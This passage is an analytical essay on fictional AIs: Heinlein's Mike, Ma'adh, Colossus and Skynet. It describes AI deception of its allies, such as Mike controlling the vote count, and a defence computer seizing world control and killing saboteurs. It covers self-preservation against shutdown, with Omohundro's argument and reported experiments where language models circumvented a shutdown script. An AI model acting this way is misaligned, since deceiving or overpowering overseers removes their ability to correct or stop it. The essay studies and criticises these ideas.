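The plot implies that Mike can be trusted because he is lonely, Mannie and the others become his friends, and so he serves them faithfully, though Heinlein never sets this out as an argument. This is believable enough in a story about three people and a computer, but it gives everyone else a reason to feel safe only if a machine that is loyal to a few people will do no harm to the rest. The novel contains a good deal of evidence against that. Mike's loyalty is why he drops rocks on Earth and deceives the colonists about who leads them.

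It also matters who befriends Mike first. He despises the Authority's staff because they never talk to him, and he has no other complaint about how they govern. The Warden is a lawyer who knows nothing about computers and would not think of talking to one. If one of the Authority's programmers had befriended Mike first, he might have spent the revolution reporting the conspirators' phone calls to the police. Walton writes that Mike has no morals or ideals and is "doing the revolution for company and human attention". That seems to me rather harsh, given his jokes and his poem, but it is a fair description of his politics.

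A defender could say that people learn to be good through friendship. Children care about their families long before they care about strangers, and Mike, on Mannie's account, is partly a baby. Ian Campbell sees Mannie's lessons about humour this way, since learning to be funny means learning not to hurt people. But Mannie only teaches Mike that some jokes are dull the second time, and never tells him that stopping the air would be wrong. Mike holds back because he wants Mannie's good opinion, so the arrangement depends on Mannie knowing what Mike is doing, and later he often doesn't. Mannie hears about the plan for Selene's death only after Mike and the Professor have discussed it, and he begins to wonder about the votes only after the election.

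Walton concludes that Mike had to die because he would otherwise have become a worse dictator than the Warden. One of her readers replied that Mike was dangerous mostly because he was secret, and that he was fairly helpless without human hands. The reader suggested that the new government could have told the public about him and disconnected him from the weapons. This is the better remedy, because it would have let people who were not his friends watch him. But only Mike's friends could have told the public, and they kept quiet.

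In *Galaxy* magazine in 1966, the critic Algis Budrys proposed a more suspicious reading, in which Mike uses his friends. Budrys thought this would explain why Mike stops talking to them once they have won. Another of Walton's readers reports that Heinlein told the novelist Gregory Benford, "Mike used the humans and then went away." That is hearsay, and it is hard to see what Mike gained from the war if he only wanted to be left alone. But Mannie has no evidence that would rule this reading out, because a computer that wanted accomplices would have behaved much like one that wanted friends until the last chapter.

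### The Blue Flood

Ian Campbell tests the idea that companionship makes a machine kind by comparing Mike with a computer that nobody befriends. *The Blue Flood* (1976) is an Arabic novel by Ahmad 'Abd al-Salam al-Baqqali, a Moroccan diplomat who mostly wrote adventure stories for young readers. In the novel, the world's best scientists have been disappearing for a generation to a secret colony in the Sahara. They do their research through Ma'adh, an artificial intelligence whose name means "refuge". They feed him all human knowledge and ask him scientific questions, but no one ever tells him a joke.

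Ma'adh also wakes up, which the scientists can only call a miracle. He decides that human beings are irrational and destructive, and plans to kill them all painlessly with a cloud of radioactive dust, the blue flood. He will then repopulate the Earth with children he is growing in artificial wombs and teaching through vibrations in their heads. 'Ali, an anthropologist the colony has abducted, smokes a drugged cigarette, describes the bliss of leaving his body, and persuades Ma'adh to seek the same experience by switching himself off. As Ma'adh dies, he kills some of the colonists and resets the minds of nearly all the others, who bow down to a marble head in his likeness.

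One of the scientists tells 'Ali an old tale about the first artificial intelligence. A philosopher asked it whether God exists, the lights twinkled, and it answered, "Yes … now!" The tale is almost identical to Brown's "Answer", so the joke had reached Morocco within about twenty years, though al-Baqqali may not have known its source. It is unclear whether he had read Heinlein. Heinlein almost certainly never read him, since nobody has translated the novel into English.

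Ian Campbell concludes from the contrast that a mind which grows up inside a human community becomes humane, while one that people keep apart becomes godlike and malevolent. He also reads *The Blue Flood* as a warning to Morocco's Westernised intellectuals against imposing rational reforms on people whose customs they disdain. That reading is persuasive, and it explains a long episode among the Bedouin that otherwise has little to do with the plot. The comparison is weaker as evidence about machines. Campbell chose the two novels partly because their computers are opposites, and the computers differ in more than their social lives. The scientists gave Ma'adh a grand task and complete freedom to pursue it, while Mike began by aiming freight. Mike also kills people, despite having plenty of company.

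Ian Campbell is hardest on Mike's friends. They never tell anyone that he is a computer, so he gets neither credit for the revolution nor the rights of a citizen, and afterwards he is still calculating launches and running the sewers. Campbell reads Mike's silence as a choice, made after hearing what the new nation has to offer him. Nobody in the novel proposes to free Mike, but Mannie plainly loves him and dials his secret number again and again after the war. Near the end, Mannie asks God, "Is a computer one of Your creatures?" Campbell answers, "Yes; but you didn't treat him like one."

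### A libertarian revolution that depends on one computer

Libertarians, who want a minimal state or none at all, have long embraced the novel. Its Moon has almost no written laws. People keep their word because their neighbours will push a serious troublemaker out of an airlock, and private judges settle disputes for a fee. The novel popularised the slogan "There ain't no such thing as a free lunch". In it, the Professor asks when a group may rightly do what would be wrong for any one of its members. A writer on Econlib calls the book "an overt attempt to re-stage the American Revolution on the Moon".

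Heinlein's manuscript file for the novel includes pamphlets about the Libertarian Party and its founding, according to the Heinlein Archive's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress (Part 1)*. Activists founded the party in 1971, five years after the book came out, so the pamphlets may show what the novel meant to its readers but cannot have been a source for it. Libertarian enthusiasm for the novel has lasted. Reason's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress Underscores How Technology Supports Freedom* (2024) is a review that the libertarian magazine asked the chatbot Grok to write. Grok's makers took its name from a word that Heinlein coined.

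The rebels oppose central power, but they win by taking over the most centralised thing on the Moon. Mike controls the telephones, the banks and the count of votes, and only three people know that he has a mind. In an online debate preserved in The Heinlein Society's *Heinlein Reader's Discussion Group* (2001), one reader argued that the plotters control the Moon as soon as they have Mike, and that the rest is a spectacle to convince the public that it took part. Another replied that the colonists freed themselves, because three million people wanted the Authority gone and Mike only improved their chances. The fighting supports the second reader, since ordinary people with improvised weapons beat the soldiers, but the election supports the first, since Mike controls the count.

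Critics who dislike the novel's politics give this more weight. Neil Easterbrook finds that the Professor's top-down command quickly replaces the colony's freedom. A Gizmodo reviewer complains that a nearly omnipotent character removes the obstacles a real movement would face. Sympathetic readers concede part of this criticism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, writes of the rebels' "unsettling dependence" on the artificial intelligence, and the Econlib writer points out that the Moon ends up with more government than it had under the Authority. Mannie begins his memoir by complaining about a bill to license and tax food stalls.

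Ian Campbell goes further and thinks Heinlein meant to show the failure of a libertarian society, since the colonists vote for an ordinary parliament as soon as they can. This seems doubtful, because Heinlein so obviously enjoys the Professor's speeches. A simpler explanation is that Heinlein needed three conspirators to beat a planet and could see no way to manage it without a computer as powerful as Mike. He does seem to have noticed the problem, because he gives the colonists their independence but takes away both the Professor, who dies on the day of victory, and Mike, who falls silent. One of Mannie's guesses is that the rebels killed Mike themselves when they spread his work among other machines before the last attack.

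## A computer that rules to keep the peace: Colossus

Unlike Mike, who gets his power by accident and uses it in secret, the defence computer Colossus gets its power publicly from a president who is glad to hand it over. D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, introduced it in his novel *Colossus* (1966), and Joseph Sargent filmed the book as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). In both versions the American government builds the computer to prevent war, which it does by taking over the world.

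### The defence computers of the 1950s

In September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb. The Soviets also had bombers that could reach the United States over the Arctic, and American radar would probably have missed them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's account of the period describes a spreading sense of fear and helplessness. The laboratory went on to develop SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), a network of computers that collected radar reports from across the continent and guided fighters and missiles towards enemy bombers.

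*Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (Earnest, Wong and Edwards, 1998), a public lecture by two veterans of SAGE and a historian, describes the project's scale. SAGE cost between four and twelve billion dollars at the prices of about 1960. Each centre had two computers, and each computer drew a million watts. At its peak, the programming took 800 people, by some estimates a fifth of all the programmers in the world.

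SAGE grew out of a computer that Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, was building to control a flight simulator. By 1949 the Navy was tired of paying for it. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Air Force became his new sponsor, and the computer's new purpose was defense against bombers. The historian Paul Edwards thinks the finished system probably would not have worked. An enemy could easily have jammed it, its testers fudged many of the results, and ballistic missiles had made it almost obsolete by the time it was complete. But it reassured people and left a lasting belief that nuclear war had a technological solution. In a passage quoted in Jindal's *Book Notes*, Edwards calls SAGE "a dream, a myth, a metaphor for total defense".

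SAGE was only semi-automatic. An officer decided whether to attack, and the computer worked out the course to the target. It also had no control over the weapons that would have struck the Soviet Union. Jones's computer controls those weapons, and no officer decides whether it attacks.

Engineers also worried that a war might start by mistake. Les Earnest, one of the lecturers, helped connect SAGE to Bomarc, an anti-aircraft missile that later carried a nuclear warhead. One of his colleagues discovered that the missiles would all rise and fire if an operator sent them simulated firing commands in "test" mode and then switched to "operate" without resetting each one. Boeing quickly fixed the fault. In October 1960 a new early-warning radar in Greenland picked up the rising Moon, and its computers reported a missile attack. Fear of an accidental war pushed the armed forces towards tighter central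 control, which meant relying on more computers, even though computers could also cause accidents.

In *We Defend Every Place*, the first chapter of *The Closed World*, Edwards (1996) argues that Americans came to see the whole globe as a closed world during the Cold War. A closed world is a "radically bounded scene of conflict", like the besieged castle in a Shakespearean tragedy, where everything that happens leads back to one struggle. He argues that computers helped create this view by making it practical to control huge forces from the centre and by encouraging people to think of world politics as a system that somebody could manage. He counts fiction as part of this way of thinking, and includes Colossus among its "disembodied, panoptic AIs", machines that have no body and watch everything.

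The real machines plausibly shaped the stories. Colossus sits inside the Rocky Mountains, and NORAD, the North American air defence command, was moving its headquarters into a Colorado mountain when the novel came out. It is harder to show that the stories shaped the machines. When Edwards explains how SAGE began, he mentions a Soviet bomb and an engineer who needed money, but no novel or film.

The fictional computer may be named after a real one. British codebreakers used an electronic computer called Colossus during the Second World War, and Kali Wallace, in Reactor's *Colossus* (2026), thinks it likely that Jones had heard of it. But the British government kept that machine secret until the 1970s, and the giant statue at Rhodes is an obvious namesake for a huge computer, so the shared name may be a coincidence.

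### How the humans lose control

The film opens with the designer, Dr Charles Forbin, walking through an enormous cavern of circuits. He seals Colossus behind metal doors and a chasm full of radiation. It has its own nuclear reactor, and nobody can get in or switch it off. More than 100,000 sensors let it monitor the world's electronic communications. The President then announces that Colossus alone will decide what counts as an attack and how to respond. Forbin is proud of this in the film, but in the novel he has doubts, which the President dismisses. EBSCO's *The Colossus Trilogy* recounts an exchange in which a colleague suggests banning scientists from reading *Frankenstein*, and Forbin replies that it should be required reading for everyone else.

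Colossus's first message is that there is another system. It has found Guardian, a Soviet defence computer that the CIA had failed to identify. Forbin remarks that Colossus may be better than its builders thought, but nobody asks whether they misjudged it in other ways.

Colossus asks for a link to Guardian. The President agrees because he hopes to learn what the Soviet machine can do, and the Soviets agree too. The computers start with multiplication tables and reach calculus in less than an hour. Forbin's staff find new results about gravitation in the printouts. Then the machines settle on a language that no human can follow.

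The two leaders, frightened, cut the link. Both computers demand it back, and when the leaders refuse, each fires a nuclear missile at the other's country. In the film, the humans restore the link in time for Colossus to stop the missile aimed at Texas, but the other missile destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town. In the novel, the computers destroy both missiles in flight, but the explosions still kill thousands. Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI* points out that the Soviets in the film were already trying to reconnect Guardian but could not do it fast enough. The governments blame the explosions on a failed missile test and a meteorite, so the public does not find out that the computers are now in charge.

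Forbin meets his Soviet counterpart in secret. The computers find out, order Soviet agents to kill the other scientist, whom they consider redundant, and put Forbin under constant watch. To exchange messages with his colleague Cleo Markham, he tells Colossus that she is his mistress and that he needs her to visit him in private. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires a woman. He answers every night, and Colossus replies that it did not ask what he wants.

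The plotters first try to overload Colossus with a program, and it has the programmers executed. They also plan to replace the triggers on the warheads with undetectable fakes, which would take three years. When Colossus orders both countries to re-aim their missiles at the rest of the world, the technicians gain an excuse to open the missiles, and the plotters celebrate. But Colossus has been watching them all along. It announces in a worldwide broadcast that it is now World Control. In the film, it detonates two warheads in their silos, killing thousands. In the novel, it sets off a sabotaged warhead in its American silo and then fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. It also orders a larger machine and evicts the population of Crete (in the film) or the Isle of Wight (in the novel) to make room for it.

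Colossus already had the missiles when the humans linked it with Guardian, so it could have forced them to make the link if they had refused, as it forced them to restore the link after they cut it. The only step they could have refused safely was switching Colossus on.

### The argument for giving a machine the missiles

The President and Forbin make a serious case for Colossus, roughly as follows. People make mistakes with nuclear weapons because they get angry or frightened and may have only minutes to decide. A computer, in a phrase from the film quoted in The Dissolve's *Part Eight*, has "no emotions, knows no fear, no hate, no envy". Nobody can tamper with this one, so no spy or deranged general can misuse it. Every enemy knows it will retaliate if attacked, so none will attack, and there will be peace.

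People do make mistakes, but it does not follow that a computer makes fewer. In 1979 NORAD's computers reported a Soviet attack because somebody had left a training tape on one of the drives. Tech Monitor's review of Edwards's book describes the world as four minutes from nuclear war. That probably exaggerates the danger, because officers checked the radars and satellites directly and found no missiles. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false. A computer free to act on its own warnings might have started a war on either occasion.

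A machine without emotions can still make mistakes because of bad information. From 1967 to 1972 the US Air Force scattered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos, and computers used their signals to guide bombers to trucks that most of the pilots never saw. Edwards reports that the guerrillas fooled the sensors with tape-recorded truck noises and bags of urine. According to a Senate subcommittee, the Air Force claimed to have destroyed far more trucks in a year than the US embassy believed North Vietnam had.

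Jones and Sargent leave this objection aside, since Colossus never mistakes a harmless event for an attack. Nobody manages to tamper with it, either. Sci-fi Interfaces calls this the one unbelievable part of the story, because no sensible engineer would build such a machine without a way to unplug it. In *Evil AI @ The Movies* (2007), a humorous series on film computers, the AI researcher David Pynadath suggests that the astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* can shut down HAL 9000 because it comes from a space programme, whereas Colossus can't be shut down because it comes from a military that fears enemy agents more than its own technology.

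That explanation seems right to me, and the novel supports it. Jack Fisher, one of the senior mathematicians on the project, is a Soviet spy, and he would have told Moscow about an off switch first. An enemy would also fear retaliation less if the President could cancel it. But sealing the machine keeps out its designers as well as the Soviets, so if some other part of the argument is wrong, nobody can correct it.

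Colossus's makers wrongly assumed that it would pursue its purpose only in the way they imagined. They wanted it to deter an attack on their own country and leave everything else alone, but they gave it the job of preventing war and never specified what it must not do to succeed. As long as two armed powers exist, one of them may attack some day, so a computer that takes the job literally will do better by ruling both. Cynthia Scott notes in the magazine *Strange Horizons* that Colossus must control humanity to attain peace, because humanity is the source of war. The American and Soviet governments already kept the peace by threatening to kill millions of people, and Colossus makes the same threat to both governments.

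Its refusal to be disarmed follows from the same purpose. Colossus could punish the saboteurs without pride or fear of death, simply because it recognises that it could not prevent war without its missiles. Researchers who study the dangers of AI call this instrumental self-preservation, meaning that a machine avoids shutdown because being switched off would stop it from achieving its goal, whatever the goal is. Sci-fi Interfaces adds that Colossus improves its own hardware and seizes resources, both of which would help with almost any goal, and that Forbin's team had done nothing to prevent this.

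Wallace doubts that the leaders were mainly worried about error. In the film, the President says he is glad he will not have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Wallace thinks the story is about leaders who want to keep the power to destroy an enemy without the blame for using it. Disarmament would also have removed the danger of a mistaken launch, but neither government considers it. The leaders' eagerness to hand over the decision would explain why nobody in the President's office thinks about what they might have to give up for peace.

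A less sympathetic critic, in an essay also titled *Colossus*, objects that the film excuses the scientists, especially Forbin, and that its warning is too implausible to be effective. The complaint about Forbin is unfair, because he ends the film as a prisoner of his own invention, and in the novel he begs it to kill him.

No government is known to have built anything as automatic as Colossus. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and could send launch orders to the country's missiles if an attack had killed its leaders. A few officers in a bunker still had to act before the system could send the orders.

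### Colossus's defence and Forbin's refusal

Colossus offers humanity "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It says it has killed thousands of people to save millions. It calls freedom an illusion and says that being dominated by a machine is "not as bad as to be dominated by others of your species". It promises a golden age in which people will come to love it and defend it out of self-interest.

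The story is both utopian and apocalyptic. The makers meant to improve human life, and Colossus still means to, but it ends human self-government everywhere. Whether this is a good trade depends partly on how likely nuclear war would be without Colossus and how many people it would kill. If the chance of war is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one war in fifty years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If such a war would kill 500 million people, the expected toll is almost 200 million, far more than Colossus kills even in the novel, where it destroys Los Angeles.

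Sci-fi Interfaces makes a similar calculation using the death toll of all past wars, which it estimates at 150 million to a billion, and concludes that a machine that thinks in numbers would consider the trade excellent. But it also objects that people stepped back from the brink of nuclear war without a dictator forcing them to. That is reassuring, though it does not prove that the risk was small.

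A stronger objection is that Colossus never tries anything gentler. Once the two computers controlled both arsenals, they could have ended the danger of nuclear war between the superpowers by refusing to fire. That would not have stopped other wars, or stopped people building new missiles, so some coercion might have been necessary later. But Colossus does not wait to find out, and it hardly tries to persuade anyone. Pynadath jokes that it could have managed with a single rule, "If X does not give me Y, then nuke X." Isaac Asimov had already imagined Machines that steer the world's economy without threatening anybody, and Sci-fi Interfaces suggests that a wiser intelligence would have explained its forecasts and shown why it was sure of them.

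*Colossus (1970)* (University of Sydney, 2022) links the computer's command "Obey me and live" to Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes, a seventeenth-century English philosopher, argued that people escape a war of everyone against everyone by submitting to a sovereign, and that a promise to obey binds them even if they make it out of fear. Colossus could use both points to justify its rule. But Hobbes also expected a sovereign to look after its subjects, because no ruler is rich or secure if the people are poor and weak. That reason may not hold for Colossus, which has its own reactor and may not need people at all once they have built its next machine. Butler's argument about machines and their keepers has the same gap.

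Forbin answers the speech with one word, "Never!" The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Colossus, the Forbin Project* finds the usual moral here, that it is better to be "human and idiotic", even at the risk of a third world war, than to surrender our autonomy to machines. The film does little to argue for this, but Forbin could have cited a good reason from the missile exchange. Colossus wiped out a Soviet town because technicians missed a deadline they were trying to meet. People who cannot remove their ruler or appeal against its decisions have to rely on it being right every time, and Colossus had already been wrong.

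Jones let Colossus's prediction come partly true. The novel ends with a second "Never", now with a question mark. *The Fall of Colossus* (1974) is set five years later. Colossus has abolished war and poverty, a growing Sect worships it, and Forbin works for it and has accepted its rule. The worship is poor evidence that Colossus governs well, since people who oppose it are beheaded. Colossus also experiments on people to learn about emotion. EBSCO describes one experiment that tests whether an artist will give his life to try to save the *Mona Lisa*, and he does.

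Forbin joins the resistance when Colossus imprisons Markham, who is now his wife. Its members destroy the computer's mind with a mathematical problem that the inhabitants of Mars have sent by radio. As it fails, Colossus tries to warn Forbin of a threat from space that it has been preparing to meet.

In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977) the Martians arrive and demand half of the Earth's oxygen, a loss that would kill about a quarter of humanity. The rebels restart the original Colossus, hoping it will save them. It decides that the Martians should have the oxygen, because the Sun will one day swallow the Earth and people will then need Mars as a refuge. Colossus used the same reasoning to justify killing thousands, but here applies it over billions of years. Forbin dies destroying the Martians' collecting machine. Colossus and the Martians then agree on a much slower method that leaves human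 life undisturbed.

The trilogy ends with Colossus as the guardian of humanity until people can guard themselves, which suggests that Jones had come to approve of it. But Colossus had been ready to sacrifice a quarter of the human race when a far less harmful solution existed. A ruler with good aims can still accept terrible harm before looking for a better option, and that is a reason to want rulers whom people can overrule.

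### A film that few people saw

Universal began the film in 1968 and then held it back, according to Trailers From Hell's *Colossus*. Pynadath attributes the delay to the film's grimness. The University of Sydney writer repeats a story that Universal made it before *2001* and did not want the two films to compete. That can hardly be right, because *2001* opened in April 1968, after more than two years in production.

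*The Forbin Project* finally opened to the public in May 1970, at one New York cinema and without publicity, and took 7,473 dollars in its first week. Universal withdrew it and released it again in August as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*. It took about 309,000 dollars in all at the cinemas that the trade paper *Variety* tracked, against a budget of two million. To advertise its products, Control Data Corporation had lent the filmmakers computers worth more than twice that budget. TCM's *Colossus* attributes the film's failure to its lack of stars and a premise ahead of its time.

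The film did better with critics than at the box office. Vincent Canby of *The New York Times* enjoyed it, and it was nominated for a Hugo, the main award in science fiction. It slowly found an audience on television and home video, and in 1980 the magazine *Cinefantastique* ranked it second among the films of the previous decade, behind *The Exorcist*. These judgements came from critics and enthusiasts, so they are weak evidence of what the general public had seen. *WarGames* (1983), in which a defence computer nearly starts a nuclear war, reached far more people.

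Admirers often describe *Colossus* as a major inspiration for *The Terminator* (1984) and its computer, Skynet. Wallace thinks this is the most obvious example of *Colossus*'s influence, but she cites no statement by James Cameron, who directed *The Terminator*. The resemblance is strong, and Cameron may well have seen *Colossus* on television, but the idea was common enough by 1984 that he could have found it elsewhere.

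Universal and the director Ron Howard announced a remake in 2007 but have never made it. Since 2023 a rumour has circulated online that somebody is suppressing the original because of its message about AI. Wallace traces most of the posts to one video whose maker could not find the film on any streaming service, and she explains that old films come and go from those services as licences expire.

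## A computer that tries to exterminate humanity: Skynet in the Terminator films

Skynet, the American defence computer in James Cameron's films *The Terminator* (1984) and *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), tries to exterminate humanity, whereas Colossus kills thousands of people so that it can rule the rest. Skynet starts a nuclear war that kills three billion people, then sends machines to hunt down the survivors. Neither film gives it a face or a voice. Viewers learn most of what they know about it from one short speech in each film, and the two speakers give different reasons for the war.

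### Two accounts of Skynet's motive

In *The Terminator*, Skynet sends a Terminator, a killing machine that looks like a man, from 2029 to Los Angeles in 1984. It is sent to murder Sarah Connor, a waitress whose future son John will lead the human resistance. The resistance sends a soldier, Kyle Reese, to protect her, and he tells her about the war. The fourth draft of the script, *Terminator* (Cameron, 1983), contains nearly all of his speech. He says the military trusted a new computer, "hooked into everything", to run its defences. The computer "got smart", saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

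Reese's account is secondhand and incomplete. He was born in the ruins after the war, and he introduces the claim that the computer got smart with "They say". He never explains why Skynet saw people as a threat, and he mentions no attempt to switch it off.

In *Terminator 2*, the resistance has captured a Terminator, reprogrammed it and sent it back to protect John, who is now ten. The Terminator explains that Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over decisions about strategic defence from human officers. Skynet learns at a geometric rate and becomes self-aware 25 days later, at 2:14 in the morning. Its awakening gets even less explanation than Mike's in Heinlein's novel. "In a panic, they try to pull the plug," the Terminator says. Skynet responds by firing its missiles at Russia, because it knows the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies in America.

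The two accounts fit together quite well. The people trying to shut Skynet down were its own operators, which would explain why it stopped distinguishing between its own side and the enemy. But the accounts differ on who is to blame. In Reese's version, Skynet turns on people whose only mistake was to trust it. In the Terminator's version, frightened people act first and Skynet defends itself. The Terminator presumably got its information from Skynet, though it sounds like the better witness because it can give the time to the minute.

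Critics often connect Skynet with the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles, partly from space. Bangor University's *The Terminator at 40* (2024) discusses the first film in the context of the plan, and an essay hosted by the digital art organisation Rhizome calls Skynet a "Reagan-like satellite defense system". Reagan announced the plan in a speech on 23 March 1983. Cameron's fourth draft is dated 20 April, four weeks later, so the speech is unlikely to have given him the idea, although it must have affected how audiences understood the film. In the draft, Skynet's customer is SAC-NORAD, the commands in charge of America's bombers, missiles and air defences, which makes Skynet closer to the computers of the 1950s than to Reagan's plan.

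### Why a machine might resist being switched off

Colossus's refusal to be disarmed was a case of instrumental self-preservation, in which a machine protects itself only as a means to its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any machine that pursues a goal efficiently will behave this way, even if nobody programs it to. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) illustrates his argument with a chess program whose only goal is to win, which gives it a reason to stay on until the game ends.

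Suppose the program wins 60 per cent of the games it finishes, and there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody will pull the plug in the middle of this one. Its chance of winning is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 per cent. If it can disable the plug without weakening its position, its chance goes back up to 60 per cent. A program that always picks the move with the best chance of winning will therefore disable the plug. It doesn't need to fear death, be conscious or resent the person holding the cord. The same reasoning applies to a robot that fetches drinks because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead" (quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2025).

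However, whether a machine resists being switched off depends on exactly what its goal is. Suppose the program's goal is for its side to win, no matter who plays the moves, and the operator is unplugging it to bring in a stronger program that wins 80 per cent of its games. It should then help the operator unplug it. A machine may also have several goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that if one of them is to respect people's wishes, we can't tell what the machine will do just from the fact that staying on would serve another.

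He adds that a catastrophe would badly set back many goals, so a machine would need rather unusual priorities to accept one in order to stay on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises the related objection that a machine trying to avoid shutdown would overthrow humanity only if it believed that nothing less would keep it running.

In principle, Skynet could have protected itself less violently by locking out its operators or copying itself to another site. But anyone left alive might have tried again to shut it down, and its operators had just shown how quickly people could change their minds about it. The war also created the resistance that smashes Skynet's defences in 2029. Skynet survived for 32 years, far longer than the few minutes it had left when it attacked, though it might otherwise have lasted for ever.

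Neither film gives Skynet a clear goal, so it is harder to say why it was trying to survive. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn* suggests that it may have reacted exactly as its makers set it up to, by defending against all attacks. That explanation works if "all attacks" includes an operator pulling the plug, but not if the goal was to defend the United States, since Skynet deliberately provokes a Russian strike on the country. Letting the operators switch it off would have served that goal better.

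So either its makers specified the goal very badly, or Skynet valued survival as an end in itself. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes one way a machine could come to do this. Suppose people want a robot to shut itself down, and reward it in training for each step towards doing so. If it comes to value the steps themselves, it will stay on to keep taking them.

Experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, offer some evidence about how real systems behave. The researchers gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script and kept working in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 2 per cent for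 o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once they explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the researchers told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped out. A machine that valued its own life should have resisted harder on hearing that. The results look more like models trying to finish an assigned task, in this case an ordinary maths exercise with very low stakes.

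### What the films add

This argument applies only to the moment in August 1997 when the operators try to shut Skynet down. The humanoid killers, the long war, the human victory and the time travel are there because the story needs them. Cameron has said that the film began with a nightmare about a metal skeleton crawling out of a fire, so he thought of the killer before the computer.

Some people survive the missiles, so Skynet has to hunt them, and they hide underground, so it needs machines that can pass for human. Reese explains that the earlier models had rubber skin and were easy to spot, but the new ones have living flesh, sweat and bad breath. John Connor teaches prisoners to storm the wire of Skynet's camps, and Skynet turns to time travel only after the resistance wins. Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* reproduces the dialogue in which a police psychologist asks why the computer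 didn't kill Connor in his own time. Reese answers "We'd won," so killing him then would have made no difference.

Skynet's use of time travel leads to both John's birth and its own creation. Reese and Sarah fall in love and conceive John, so the resistance has its leader only because Skynet tried to prevent his birth. In *Terminator 2*, Cyberdyne, the company that builds Skynet, gets its ideas from the wreckage of the Terminator sent to kill Sarah. The time travel has no bearing on whether a computer would resist being switched off, but the films are so vivid that people have argued ever since about whether Skynet is a useful picture of the danger from AI.

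### Earlier machines that kill

Writers had imagined machines that try to kill everyone long before The Terminator came out in 1984. In Philip K. Dick's short story "Second Variety" (1953), the Americans fight the Soviet Union with "claws", small robots with whirling blades. Automatic underground factories build the claws and can improve the designs. Soon they are producing claws that look like people, including a wounded soldier and a little boy clutching a teddy bear, and soldiers on both sides let them into their bunkers out of pity. An American officer sends a woman by rocket to the last human base, on the Moon, then sees several identical women walking towards him and realises that she was a claw. He takes some comfort in the thought that the different types have begun making weapons to use on one another.

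Dick's claws are the clearest forerunners of the Terminator. He got more horror out of the disguise than Cameron did, because the audience knows who the machine is for most of *The Terminator*. But the claws don't much resemble Skynet. People built them to kill and let them get better at it, and nothing in the story requires them to have decided anything about humanity.

Fred Saberhagen's Berserkers, which first appeared in a magazine story in 1963, are enormous automatic warships. An alien race built them to win a war that ended long ago, and both sides have since died out. The ships still follow their basic order to destroy all life wherever they find it. They make some decisions at random, using the decay of radioactive atoms, so that enemies cannot predict their tactics. Humans pose no special threat to them, and they would sterilise a planet that had only moss just as thoroughly.

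AM, in Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), comes much closer. The Americans, Russians and Chinese each build a computer to run a world war too complicated for people to manage. One of the computers becomes conscious, absorbs the other two and kills everybody on Earth except five people, whom it has kept alive and tortured for 109 years. AM does this out of hatred, because its makers gave it a mind and no way to use it except for war. When the narrator, Ted, saves the other four by killing them or helping them to die, AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't kill itself.

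Skynet does not seem to share AM's hatred of people. In Cameron's draft, it puts survivors in camps for "orderly disposal", burns numbers into their arms with a laser and keeps a few alive to load the bodies. The echo of the Nazi camps is deliberate and horrible, but Skynet shows no sign of enjoying the killing. Unlike AM, which needs its victims, it would be satisfied if people were gone.

Skynet's reason for killing also leaves more room for peace. A Berserker will never stop because killing is its job, and neither will AM, because it enjoys revenge. If Skynet kills people only because they may switch it off, a promise to leave it running might in principle have satisfied it. Nobody in either film suggests this, and people who had just tried to switch Skynet off would have had difficulty making the promise believable.

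### Ellison's complaint about *The Terminator*

Ellison did complain that Cameron had taken his work, but his complaint concerned "Soldier", a 1964 episode he wrote for the television series *The Outer Limits*, rather than AM. In "Soldier", two enemy soldiers from the future end up fighting in the present. Den of Geek's *Did The Terminator Rip Off an Obscure 1960s TV Show?* recounts his side. He saw the film, decided he had a case, and had his lawyers contact Hemdale, which produced it, and Orion, which distributed it. His best evidence was an interview for the magazine *Starlog* in which, he said, Cameron had traced the story to "a couple of Outer Limits segments". Ellison had already won a plagiarism case against the ABC network, so the companies had reason to take him seriously.

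Orion settled with Ellison over Cameron's objections and added a credit to later prints and home video releases, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Forty Years Ago*. Cameron has always denied the charge. Accounts differ about whether Ellison went to court. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *The Terminator* refers to a lawsuit, while the fan site The Terminator Fans finds no sign that he filed a complaint and reports his estimate that he received about $65,000.

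Companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial, so a settlement isn't an admission. If Cameron did make the remark to *Starlog*, it would be much better evidence of influence than anyone has produced for *Colossus*. But it would only explain the chase, because both of Ellison's soldiers are human and "Soldier" contains no computer that wipes out humanity.

### The Terminator that protects people

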